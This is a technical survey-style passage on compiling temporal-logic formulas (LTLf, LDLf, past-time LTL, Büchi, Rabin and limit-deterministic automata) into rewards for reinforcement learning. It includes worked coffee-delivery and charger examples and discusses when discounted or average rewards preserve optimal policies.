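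The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a point of a trace if some stretch starting there matches the pattern ρ and φ is true where the stretch ends. A pattern is built from conditions on single steps using ";" (one after the other), "+" (either) and "*" (zero or more repetitions). It can also contain a test φ?, which checks that φ is true without using up a step. The formula [ρ]φ, short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ, requires φ to be true at the end of every matching stretch. The formula "end" abbreviates [true]ff, where true matches any single step and ff is always false. It requires ff to be true after any further step, so it holds only when no steps are left.

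LDLf can express every LTLf formula, because "next φ" translates to ⟨true⟩(φ ∧ ¬end) and "φ until ψ" to ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩(ψ ∧ ¬end). The condition ¬end excludes the point just after the last step, where LDLf formulas can be evaluated but LTLf formulas cannot.

Patterns are convenient for describing routines. Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who should check a patient (a) and update the record (b), as many times as needed, and then upload the records (c) before starting again. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end. Their LTLf version joins five conditions and can become much more complicated if a, b and c can happen at the same step.

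### From formula to automaton

The translation uses progression, which takes a formula and the next label and computes what the rest of the trace has to satisfy. For ⟨ρ*⟩φ, for instance, there are two possibilities: either the repetition stops and φ must be true now, or the trace matches ρ once more. Applied to the coffee formula, progression gives four states:

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Next state |
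|---|---|---|
| *searching* | ⟨(¬c)*; c; (¬o)*; o⟩end | *carrying* on c, otherwise *searching* |
| *carrying* | ⟨(¬o)*; o⟩end | *delivered* on o, otherwise *carrying* |
| *delivered* (accepting) | end | *finished* on any label |
| *finished* | ff | *finished* on any label |

A state is accepting if the trace may stop there, which is true only of *delivered*.

In this example, each label allows only one next state, but other formulas can allow several because a step can fit more than one place in a pattern. The result is a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which accepts a trace if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Each state is a set of subformulas that must all hold on the rest of the trace, so the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

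To calculate the reward, we need to know whether any run of the NFA accepts the history so far. The next stage therefore builds a DFA whose state is the set of NFA states that the history could have reached. This can cause a second exponential increase in size. For example, a reward for having picked up coffee exactly ten steps ago is written ⟨true*; c; true; …; true⟩end, with ten copies of "true" after c. An NFA needs only 12 states for this, since it can start counting at any pickup. A DFA has to keep track of every pickup in the last eleven steps, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

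Together, the two stages can produce a DFA of doubly exponential size, and sometimes no smaller one exists. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give an example in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*. An agent performs sequences of actions and, when a command arrives, must repeat some sequence of length n that it has performed before. An LTLf formula of length proportional to n² can describe this task, but a DFA must track which sequences have occurred. With two actions there are 2ⁿ sequences of length n, and so 2^(2ⁿ) sets of sequences. That is 65,536 sets for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Brafman and colleagues say that the DFA is manageable in most cases, citing experiments by Tabakov and Vardi.

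Finally, minimisation merges states that accept the same continuations. It takes time polynomial in the size of the DFA and gives a unique smallest automaton. Even the coffee formula needs minimisation. One step after a delivery, progression leaves ff, and a step later it leaves no possibilities. These are different sets of NFA states, but neither has a continuation that earns a reward, so minimisation merges them into *finished*.

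### Adding the automaton to the environment

With m formulas, a state of the product MDP consists of the environment's state s and the current states u₁, …, u_m of the m automata. The agent has the same actions as before. The probability of moving from (s, u₁, …, u_m) to (s′, u₁′, …, u_m′) under action a is

p(s′ | s, a) if each automaton moves from uᵢ to uᵢ′ on the label of this step, and 0 otherwise.

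The reward is the sum of the rᵢ whose automata are in an accepting state after the step. (In the original paper, the automata read the state that the agent leaves and the action it takes. The example here uses labels on transitions, as reward machines do, so that arriving at the office counts immediately.)

On a 10 × 10 grid, the coffee task has 4 × 100 = 400 product states, but some can never occur. If the robot starts away from the coffee, it is never on the coffee square while *searching* or in the office while *carrying*, and the automaton is in *delivered* only when the robot is in the office. That leaves 99 + 99 + 1 + 100 = 299 states.

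Suppose the coffee is 5 steps from the start, the office is 7 steps from the coffee, and the robot's moves always succeed. The robot can deliver at step 12, and with γ = 0.9 the value of this delivery is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314. The same square can have very different values depending on the automaton's state. On the last square before the office, the value is 1 if the robot is carrying coffee, 0 if it has finished, and 0.9¹², or about 0.282, if it must first go back 6 steps for the coffee and then walk 7 steps to the office.

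Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original task, in a sense defined earlier by Bacchus and colleagues. Each history of the original task corresponds to exactly one history of the product, with the same probabilities and rewards, because the automata are deterministic and the history therefore determines their states. A policy for the product thus gives a policy for the original task with the same value. To follow it, the agent runs the automata on the history so far and takes the action that the product policy assigns to the current combination of states.

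An optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task, even compared with policies that use details of the history that the automata do not record. Any such policy can also run in the product, where it has the same value, and because the product is an ordinary MDP, no policy that uses the history beats the best memoryless one. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* that, for tasks with a fixed horizon, near-optimal policies carry over too, which is useful because planners for large problems often find only approximate solutions.

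A learning agent can run the automata while it acts and give their states, along with the environment's state, to a standard learning algorithm, so it doesn't have to construct the product in advance.

How a program stores the automaton's state also affects the size of the problem. Camacho and colleagues use one true-or-false variable for each automaton state. Miao, Lu and colleagues object in *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023) that this gives 2^|Q| × |S| combinations, where Q is the set of automaton states, while a single variable with |Q| possible values gives |Q| × |S|. For the coffee task, the two methods give 1,600 and 400 combinations. The extra 1,200 never occur, because only one of the true-or-false variables is true at a time, but an algorithm may still account for them unless it is designed to exclude them.

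### When the formula stays true

The product gives a reward after every history that satisfies the formula, which may be more often than the designer intended. If the coffee formula ended in tt instead of "end", it would stay true after the delivery. The robot would receive 1 at step 12 and at every later step, for a total value of about 3.14 instead of 0.314.

Camacho and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that should receive a reward of 100 when its patient takes medication after lunch. Their first formula combines "eventually medication" with "no medication until lunch", and once it is true it stays true. If lunch comes at step 3 of ten and the medication at step 4, the robot receives the reward at every step from 4 to 10, for a total of 700 without discounting. To give the reward only once, they add the condition that the first medication happens at the last step of the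 history.

The formula "always (request → eventually coffee)" has a less obvious version of this problem, familiar from the earlier example: it also rewards a robot that nobody asks for coffee. Its automaton simply stays in the accepting state *clear*. It is safer to describe the moment of service:

⟨true*; request ∧ ¬coffee; (¬coffee)*; coffee⟩end

This formula is true only if coffee arrives at the latest step and a request was outstanding, so an idle robot earns nothing. However, it gives the robot a reason to encourage requests. A simple way to catch formulas that reward idleness is to look for accepting states in which the automaton can remain while nothing happens.

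Designers who want to reward only complete traces can use the "stop" action of Brafman and colleagues, with "done ∧ φᵢ" in place of each formula φᵢ. Some care is needed here. LDLf evaluates a bare "done" at the first step of the trace, so the condition should be ⟨true*; done⟩end, which requires it at the last step. Stopping also adds a step to the trace, so the office visit can no longer be the last step. A version of the coffee formula for complete traces is

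⟨(¬c)*; c; (¬o)*; o; true*; done⟩end

The robot now earns 1 if it has delivered the coffee at any time before stopping, however late.

The stop action does not fix the formula about requests, because a robot that stops before anyone asks for coffee has left no request unserved and collects the full reward.

### Formulas about the past

Bacchus and colleagues use formulas that look back from the current step, so they do not need to mention the end of the trace. In their logic, the coffee reward is

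o and previously (not o since F),

where F, the first pickup, is "c and not previously once c".

Regression, the counterpart of progression, computes what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. "Once c" is true now if c is true now or "once c" was true at the previous step. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous step. The coffee reward therefore needs only two bits of memory, one for whether "once c" was true at the previous step and one for whether "not o since F" was. Three of the four combinations can occur, corresponding to a robot that is searching, carrying coffee or finished.

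With this method, a past-time formula with k subformulas needs at most 2^k states, apart from the start state, because the current label and the truth values of the subformulas one step ago determine which subformulas are true now. By comparison, the worst case for LTLf is doubly exponential.

However, some past-time formulas have to be much longer than their LTLf equivalents. Repeating an earlier sequence requires a machine with about 2^(2ⁿ) states, so a past-time formula must have at least about 2ⁿ subformulas, while the LTLf formula has length proportional to n². Neither notation is always smaller, so the better choice depends on the task.

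### Building only the states that a search visits

Some planning methods construct states one at a time as they search forward from the start, and may visit only a small part of the MDP. A translation that begins by listing every product state would waste this advantage. According to Thiébaux and colleagues, there seems to be no cheap way to keep the product small during such a search when the formulas are about the past. This is why they switched to future-time formulas with the "$" symbol. In their logic, $FLTL, the coffee task is

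¬c U (c ∧ ○(¬o U (o ∧ $)))

where U is the weak until. When the robot picks up coffee, progression leaves ¬o U (o ∧ $). When it reaches the office, the formula can be true only if $ is true, so the robot receives the reward and nothing remains to be satisfied. Each product state pairs an environment state with the formulas that remain, and the planner creates it only when the search gets there.

The resulting MDP may not be the smallest possible. Thiébaux and colleagues prove a weaker property called blind minimality, which means that no smaller MDP can be built without examining parts of the state space that the search might never visit. Brafman and colleagues point out that many $FLTL formulas do not describe sensible rewards, and the main results cover only a restricted class of formulas.

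LDLf formulas also allow forward construction, since progression needs only the current set of NFA states and the next label. This may create duplicate states, as it did for *finished* in the coffee example. Brafman and colleagues claimed blind minimality for this method in a preliminary version of their paper but dropped the claim in the published version, where they suggest minimising the automata first and then exploring the product forwards. The automata are usually much smaller than the MDP, so minimising them takes little computation, and the search still creates only reachable product states.

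### One target for many languages

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) argues that no single language suits every reward. It proposes reward machines as a common format into which designers can translate several languages, including LTLf, LDLf, past-time LTL, regular expressions and parts of the agent programming language Golog. Designers can also translate LTL formulas over infinite traces if a finite prefix is enough to establish success or failure.

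The translation runs the formulas' DFAs together, as in the product above. If the DFAs have m₁, …, m_n states, the reward machine needs at most m₁ × … × m_n states. Since the translation uses only the DFAs, a designer can write one reward as a regular expression and another as a past-time formula, and a learning algorithm designed for reward machines can use both.

But the bound is the product of the automata's sizes, so ten formulas whose automata have four states each can give 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, before counting the states of the environment.

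### Merging the automata

Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is minimal if each formula's DFA is minimal. De Giacomo and colleagues nevertheless find machines that can be far smaller. To see how both can be right, add a tea square t to the grid and give a reward of 1 for each of these formulas:

⟨(¬c ∧ ¬t)*; c; (¬o)*; o⟩end

⟨(¬c ∧ ¬t)*; t; (¬o)*; o⟩end

The robot now earns 1 for taking its first drink to the office, whether the drink is coffee or tea. Each formula has a DFA with four states. The number of states in the combined machine depends on how we build it:

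| Construction | States |
|---|---|
| All pairs of automaton states | 16 |
| Pairs that can occur | 6 |
| Merged machine with rewards on states | 4 |
| Merged machine with rewards on transitions | 3 |

The minimality proof shows that for any two of the 16 pairs, some continuation satisfies a formula from one pair but not from the other. So no two pairs can be merged if the machine has to output which formulas are true. The proof does not show that every pair can occur, and ten cannot. For example, the robot's first drink cannot be both coffee and tea.

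De Giacomo and colleagues keep only the total reward. They sum the automata's outputs and minimise the result, which merges "carrying coffee" with "carrying tea" because both lead to a reward of 1 at the office. If tea were worth 2, these two states would have to stay separate. Putting the rewards on transitions saves another state by merging *delivered* with *finished*, as it did for the two-state coffee machine. Brafman and colleagues had already noted that further minimisation is possible if the designer doesn't need to distinguish the formulas.

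De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the gap can be factorial. They use n formulas, where the i-th gives a reward at step i if pᵢ is the only true proposition. (As printed, the formulas stay true after that step, so they also need the condition that the step is the last one.) The i-th DFA must count to i, so the full product has at least on the order of n! states, and n! is about 3.6 million for n = 10. The merged machine needs only one counter, with about n states. However, the automata all count the same steps, so the number of reachable state combinations also grows only linearly with n. A planner that builds the product forwards would avoid the factorial growth even without merging.

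Merging allows a formula to have four reward values without adding states. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula temporarily true if it is true now but some continuation makes it false, and permanently true if every continuation keeps it true. They define temporarily and permanently false in the same way. The DFA's state determines which of the four applies, so only the machine's outputs have to change. In Cliff Walking, a grid task with a goal and a cliff, they use the formula "(not cliff) until goal". The agent receives −1 while the formula is temporarily false, +1 when it becomes permanently true and −100 when it becomes permanently false.

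These four numbers are easy to get wrong. In the coffee automaton, the formula is permanently false in *finished*, so a penalty for permanent falsity would punish the robot at every step after a successful delivery. De Giacomo and colleagues make a similar mistake in a taxi task. To penalise illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, they give −10 when "eventually bad action" is temporarily true. But after a bad action this formula is permanently true, for which they give 0, so the agent never receives the penalty. The formula "eventually (bad action and last)", where "last" means the last step of the history, gives the intended penalty because it is temporarily true exactly when the latest action was bad.

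## Compiling formulas about endless behaviour

The constructions for LTLf and LDLf evaluate a formula on the history, which does not work for "always eventually charger" on an infinite trace. Whatever the robot has done so far, it can still satisfy the formula by returning to its charger regularly, or violate it by never returning. The automaton therefore has to accept or reject a trace by what happens infinitely often in it, and the designer needs a reward whose optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

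### Acceptance by what recurs

A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a DFA, but it accepts an infinite trace if a run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for the charger formula. The automaton is in the accepting state *charging* after every label that contains "charger" and in *away* after every other label. If the robot charges every hundred steps, the run visits *charging* infinitely often. If it charges a million times and then never again, the number of visits is finite and the automaton rejects the trace. Some papers mark transitions instead of states as accepting, which doesn't change what the automata can express.

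A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of states. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. One pair is enough for "eventually always p". G contains the state the automaton enters when p is true, and B contains the state it enters when p is false. Every ω-regular objective, a set of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise, has a deterministic Rabin automaton. This includes every objective expressible in LTL.

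Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express all of these objectives, and "eventually always p" is the standard example. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy this formula. It would accept the trace on which p is always true, so it would be in an accepting state after some n₁ steps. If p then failed for one step and held forever after, the trace would still satisfy the formula, so the automaton would reach an accepting state again after some n₂ more steps with p. Repeating this forever gives a trace that visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. But p also fails infinitely often on this trace, so it does not satisfy the formula, which is a contradiction. The argument needs determinism because it assumes that the states visited while reading a prefix do not depend on what comes later.

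### A single guess

A small amount of nondeterminism solves the problem. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts. All accepting states are in the second part, which is deterministic and which a run can never leave. The run moves from the first part to the second by a jump, written ε, that reads no label. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give this automaton for "eventually always p" (the state names are added here):

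| State | p is true | p is false | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| *waiting* | *waiting* | *waiting* | to *committed* |
| *committed* (accepting) | *committed* | *failed* | none |
| *failed* | *failed* | *failed* | none |

In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agent should take it once it can keep p true from then on. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe the jump as a guess about the future, which the agent cannot take back until the next episode. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) still uses automata of this kind, in which a run jumps at most once.

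An agent that jumps too early can end up in *failed* on a trace that satisfies the formula. If p fails once after the jump and then holds forever, the formula is true but the run visits *committed* only finitely often. So the probability of acceptance in the product can be lower than the satisfaction probability, though never higher. The automaton is still suitable because some policy for the product achieves the best satisfaction probability, but not every automaton with jumps has this property. For example, an automaton might require a jump at the start, either to a state that accepts if the next label is "heads" or to one that accepts if it is "tails". Every sequence of coin flips has an accepting run, but the agent has to choose before the flip, so it succeeds only half the time.

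Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if this loss does not occur in any environment. The standard translations from LTL produce limit-deterministic automata with this property.

### End components

An end component of the product MDP is a set of states with at least one permitted action for each state. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other.

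*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) relies on two facts from de Alfaro's 1998 thesis. First, an agent in an end component can stay there forever and, with probability one, take every permitted action in every state of the component infinitely often. Second, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability one.

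An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. By the first fact, an agent that reaches such a component can satisfy the Büchi condition with probability one. By the second, traces that visit accepting states infinitely often eventually stay in an accepting end component, except for a set of traces with probability zero. So the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there.

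Suppose a robot shuttles between a ward and a charger, and a staircase near the ward leads to a basement the robot cannot leave. The ward, the charger and the moves between them form an accepting end component. The basement is an end component without a charger. If there is a 1% chance on each trip that the robot falls down the stairs, the ward and the charger no longer form an end component, because the permitted moves can lead out. The robot survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0, so if it keeps shuttling, it fails with probability one.

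If the designer knows the transition probabilities, an algorithm can find the accepting end components from the graph of possible transitions and compute the best way to reach them, both in polynomial time. A learner does not know which transitions are possible. Model-free methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state without estimating transition probabilities, need a reward instead.

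### A reward of 1 at each accepting state

The obvious choice is to give a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Action A leads for certain to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a state with no way out and no reward. With ordinary discounting, the values are

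A: 1/(1 − γ²)  B: α/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 50.3 and B is worth 60. The agent therefore chooses B and satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, although A satisfies it with certainty. B is worth more whenever α > 1/(1 + γ), so bringing γ closer to 1 makes the problem slightly worse. The paper says that any α above ½ causes the failure for every γ, but this is true only in the limit as γ approaches 1. The failure occurs because the reward depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

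### The Rabin-based reward and its counterexamples

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), an early attempt to learn from LTL formulas, used a more elaborate reward of this type. It translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and defined one reward function for each pair, positive in Gᵢ, negative in Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere. The designer runs the learner once for each pair and checks the resulting policies. Sadigh and colleagues stated as their main theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, the method finds such a policy for at least one pair, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

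Hahn and colleagues disproved this with two small examples. The first is a grid of two rows and two columns. The robot starts in one corner. Its neighbour in the same row has the label g₀, its neighbour in the same column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. In every cell, the robot can rest, or it can "go", which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

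(eventually always g₀ or eventually always g₁) and always not b

The robot should go once and then rest wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula with certainty. But the automaton has two pairs, one for g₀ and one for g₁, and each reward function uses only one of them, so neither leads to this policy. Under the reward for g₀, a robot that lands on g₁ receives a penalty at every step it rests there. It does better to go again, which may return it to the start for another try but may also land it on b. With p = ½, its probability x of ending up on g₀ satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = 2/3. In general this probability is 1/(2 − p), and under the reward for g₁ the probability of ending up on g₁ is 1/(1 + p).

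Different traces can satisfy a Rabin automaton through different pairs, but the reward uses one pair fixed in advance. With a limit-deterministic automaton, the robot can wait to see which cell it lands in and then jump to the part of the automaton for that cell.

The second counterexample has only one pair, and its B set is empty, so there is no penalty to increase. As with A and B above, the choice is between a certain success with infrequent rewards and a gamble with frequent ones. Using Büchi acceptance is therefore not enough without a different reward. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) credits Hasanbeig and colleagues with the first reward based on limit-deterministic automata, but Bozkurt and colleagues point out that this reward can also miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty.

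### Jumping to a sink

Hahn and colleagues' repair turns "infinitely often" into "eventually". They add a sink state t to the product MDP. At each accepting visit, the agent moves to t with probability 1 − λ (the paper writes ζ for λ) and otherwise continues as before. Reaching t gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. There is no other reward and no discounting, so a policy's value is its probability of reaching t.

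A trace with k accepting visits reaches t with probability 1 − λᵏ. If the visits never stop, this probability tends to 1, however far apart they are. Option A is now worth 1 and option B is worth α. If the visits stop, the agent may already have collected the reward. With λ = 0.99, a trace with exactly ten accepting visits earns an expected reward of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, although it does not satisfy the formula.

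Suppose the only alternative satisfies the formula with probability 0.05 and makes no accepting visits when it fails. Its value is 0.05, so the agent prefers the policy that always fails. With λ = 0.999, the failing policy's ten visits are worth only 0.01, so the agent correctly chooses the alternative.

To find how close to 1 λ must be, let a be the probability that a policy's run is accepting, and f the expected number of accepting visits before the run enters the component where it stays. Since 1 − λᵏ is at most k(1 − λ), the policy's value v satisfies

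a ≤ v ≤ a + (1 − λ)f

A finite product has only finitely many memoryless policies. Let f_max be the largest f among them, and δ the difference in a between an optimal policy and the best non-optimal one. If (1 − λ)f_max < δ, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. In the example, f_max is 10 and δ is 0.05, so any λ above 0.995 meets this condition.

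Both f_max and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Suppose a robot can choose between two chargers. On the way to the first, it falls down the stairs with a small probability ε on every lap, so it eventually fails with certainty. To reach the second, it must cross a ledge once, with a 10% chance of falling, and is safe from then on. The second charger is clearly better, with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 against 0. But the value of the first, counted from a visit to it, is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − ε)):

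| λ | ε = 1/1,000 | ε = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.500 |

An agent that has reached the first charger should leave for the second, and leaving is worth 0.9 for every λ. With λ = 0.99, the agent stays whether ε is 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. With λ = 0.999, it leaves if ε is 1/1,000 but stays if ε is 1/10,000. For any fixed λ, a small enough positive ε makes the agent stay when it should leave. No finite number of safe laps can prove that ε is zero, and this also limits what any learner can guarantee from finitely many samples.

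*Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a software tool for learning from such objectives. It says that all but one of the tool's built-in reward schemes for these objectives guarantee a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. For the sink, this guarantee holds only if λ is above the unknown threshold.

The exception is when some policy satisfies the formula with probability one. Every λ strictly between 0 and 1 then works in theory, because only policies that never fail have value 1. In practice, the difference in value between these policies and others may be too small to measure. With λ = 0.5, a policy that makes twenty accepting visits and then fails has a value within a millionth of 1. Hahn and colleagues tested this by training Q-learning for 20,000 episodes at each setting on a 41-state model. In the model, one chain of states has accepting transitions throughout but leads to failure,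 while the other has none until it reaches an accepting end component. For small λ, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, and since the tool mixes all the actions that seem best, the resulting policy succeeded half the time. For large λ, it chose the chain that leads to the accepting end component.

### Two discount factors

A λ close to 1 also delays the reward. On average, the agent needs 1/(1 − λ) accepting visits to reach the sink, which is 100 visits for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that this requires long training episodes.

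The agent can instead receive the expected reward in instalments. Suppose it gets 1 − λ at each accepting visit, and its discount factor is λ at accepting states and 1 everywhere else. After k visits the total is

(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − λᵏ

the same as the probability of reaching the sink.

Bozkurt and colleagues use this scheme but add a second discount factor γ, slightly below 1, at all non-accepting states. They write γ_B for the discount factor at accepting states, where the reward is 1 − γ_B. The second factor is needed for end components with no accepting states. If the discount factor there were 1 and the reward 0, Bellman's equation would require only that each state's value equal that of the best next state. Any constant satisfies this, so Q-learning would never lower its estimates if they all started at 1. With γ below 1, the only solution is the correct value, 0.

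However, γ also penalises the time between accepting visits, so it has to be much closer to 1 than γ_B. For a loop with n ordinary steps between accepting visits, the value at an accepting state is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ)

Bozkurt and colleagues use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, which gives a loop that visits an accepting state every tenth step a value of 0.991. If both factors were 0.99, the loop's value would be only 0.105, and the agent would prefer an 11% chance of reaching a loop that visits an accepting state at every step.

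Their theorem states that if (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, each memoryless policy's value in the product tends to its probability of satisfying the Büchi condition. The proof bounds this value from both sides, with errors that vanish in the limit. Discounting lowers the value of successful traces by a factor that depends on how long they take to reach an accepting component and to return to accepting states. Failing traces add at most the reward for the accepting visits they make before they fail.

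Since there are finitely many such policies, some γ below 1 is close enough, but the threshold again depends on the unknown environment. γ must be high enough to keep the errors below half the smallest difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. Delays also lower the value. If the agent needs 100,000 steps to reach its first accepting state, even γ = 0.99999 reduces the value to about 0.37.

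In one test task, a robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it wakes the baby. The formula becomes an automaton with 47 states, and the product has 940. After 100,000 episodes the robot had learned the patrol, including the detour to the adult.

### Variants since 2023

*Eventual discounting*, proposed by Voloshin and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and applies the discount factor γ only there. A trace with k accepting visits earns (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), so this method ranks policies exactly as the sink does with λ = γ. What the paper adds is a guarantee for every γ, not only in the limit. If O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing traces, the learned optimum falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

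2 · log(1/γ) · O

With O = 10, the bound is about 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999. The inequality for the sink already implies a similar bound. For the robot that falls once in a thousand laps, O is at least about 1,000, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is 20, which is too large to constrain a probability. In a finite environment O is always finite, but with infinitely many policies it can be infinite. Some policies then succeed arbitrarily long before they fail, and Voloshin and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid this difficulty without strong assumptions about the environment.

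Eventual discounting also brings back the discount factor of 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) shows that this can give the Bellman equation several solutions, a problem overlooked in many earlier papers, and proposes a condition to identify the right one. A follow-up, *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), notes that the condition that ensures a unique solution may not hold while the learner is still updating its policy.

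*ω-regular reward machines* are for designers who care about speed or cost as well as endless behaviour. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms, with a live wire hanging across the shortest route. The robot can take a longer route, or it can try to fix the wire and risk breaking down with probability 1/5. An ordinary reward machine that rewards each completed round can make the risk worthwhile. An ω-regular reward machine also has accepting transitions. The agent first maximises the probability of taking these infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward, so the robot takes the longer route.

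A best policy may not exist under this ordering. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at each step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and must choose b infinitely often. Switching from a to b later always earns more, but the agent must switch at some point. The method therefore guarantees a policy with the best satisfaction probability and a discounted reward as close as desired to the upper limit for such policies. It combines the sink with a weight f on reaching it, and both f and λ must be large enough for the environment. Nine experiments used weights from 10 to 500 and values of λ from 0 to 0.99. The researchers checked the learned values against exact ones computed from the known model, which is impossible when the environment is unknown.

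*Average-reward methods* suit an agent that learns during one endless run, without resets. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give a reward of 1 at each accepting transition and maximise the long-run mean. This reward is close to the one that failed earlier, and it works only under two restrictions. The agent must be able to get from every state of the environment to every other, which rules out environments where a risky action can cause a permanent loss. The formula must also stay true when any finite prefix is added to a trace that satisfies it. "Always eventually charger" meets this second restriction, but "never enter the danger zone" does not.

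Even then, the automaton can get stuck. For "eventually always p, or eventually always not p", an agent that jumps to the part for p can never reach the part for not p. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its start and incurs a penalty. The restriction on formulas makes this safe, because whatever happened before the last reset is only a prefix. If the penalty is high enough, every memoryless policy for the product that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The restriction to memoryless policies is necessary because an agent with memory could keep p true for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, and so on. It would get the same average reward as an agent that keeps p true forever, although p fails between the stretches.

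The cost must exceed 1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on how often a policy resets if it never stops resetting. If, among such policies, the one that resets least often does so once every 500 steps, the cost must be above 500. So this method also has a parameter whose safe value depends on the unknown environment, unlike the translation to average reward in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which has no parameter to tune.

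## Whether discounted or average reward can stand in for a temporal-logic goal

The discounted schemes for endless behaviour all have a parameter whose safe value depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no bounded discounted reward can avoid this dependence, even if the goal is only to reach a certain state. Limit-average reward can replace every ω-regular objective, but the general construction needs a very large reward machine.

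### Optimality-preserving translations

A translation starts from what the designer knows: the states S, the actions A, the start state, the labelling function L and the formula φ. From these it computes a reward. The translation is *optimality-preserving* if, for every choice of the transition probabilities P,

every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for φ,

where "optimal for φ" means having the highest satisfaction probability. The condition goes only one way. The reward may favour some of the optimal policies, such as the faster ones, but it must never make a worse policy optimal.

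The designer has to fix the reward, including any discount factor, without knowing P. If the reward could depend on P, the problem would be trivial, because the designer could compute an optimal policy and give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with it. The sink construction does not meet the definition, because its λ has to be chosen according to P.

### Discounted reward and reaching a goal

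Suppose a robot must reach a goal and starts by choosing between two actions. Action 1 takes it to the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Action 2 succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice for "eventually goal".

If the robot receives 1 on arrival, action 1 is worth 0.9 and action 2 is worth

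0.01γ + 0.01 · 0.99γ² + … = 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ)

At γ = 0.95 this is about 0.16, so the robot chooses action 1. Action 2 is worth more only if γ is above 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989. If the robot leaves the waiting state with probability p per step, the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1p):

| p | Average wait in steps | γ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9890 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99889 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999889 |
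| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9999889 |

No γ below 1 is high enough for every p. The robot can also lose much more than a tenth of its chance of success. At γ = 0.95 and p = 1/2,000, action 2 is worth about 0.0094, so the robot would prefer an action that succeeds 1% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret Alur and colleagues' result as also ruling out translations that preserve near-optimality.

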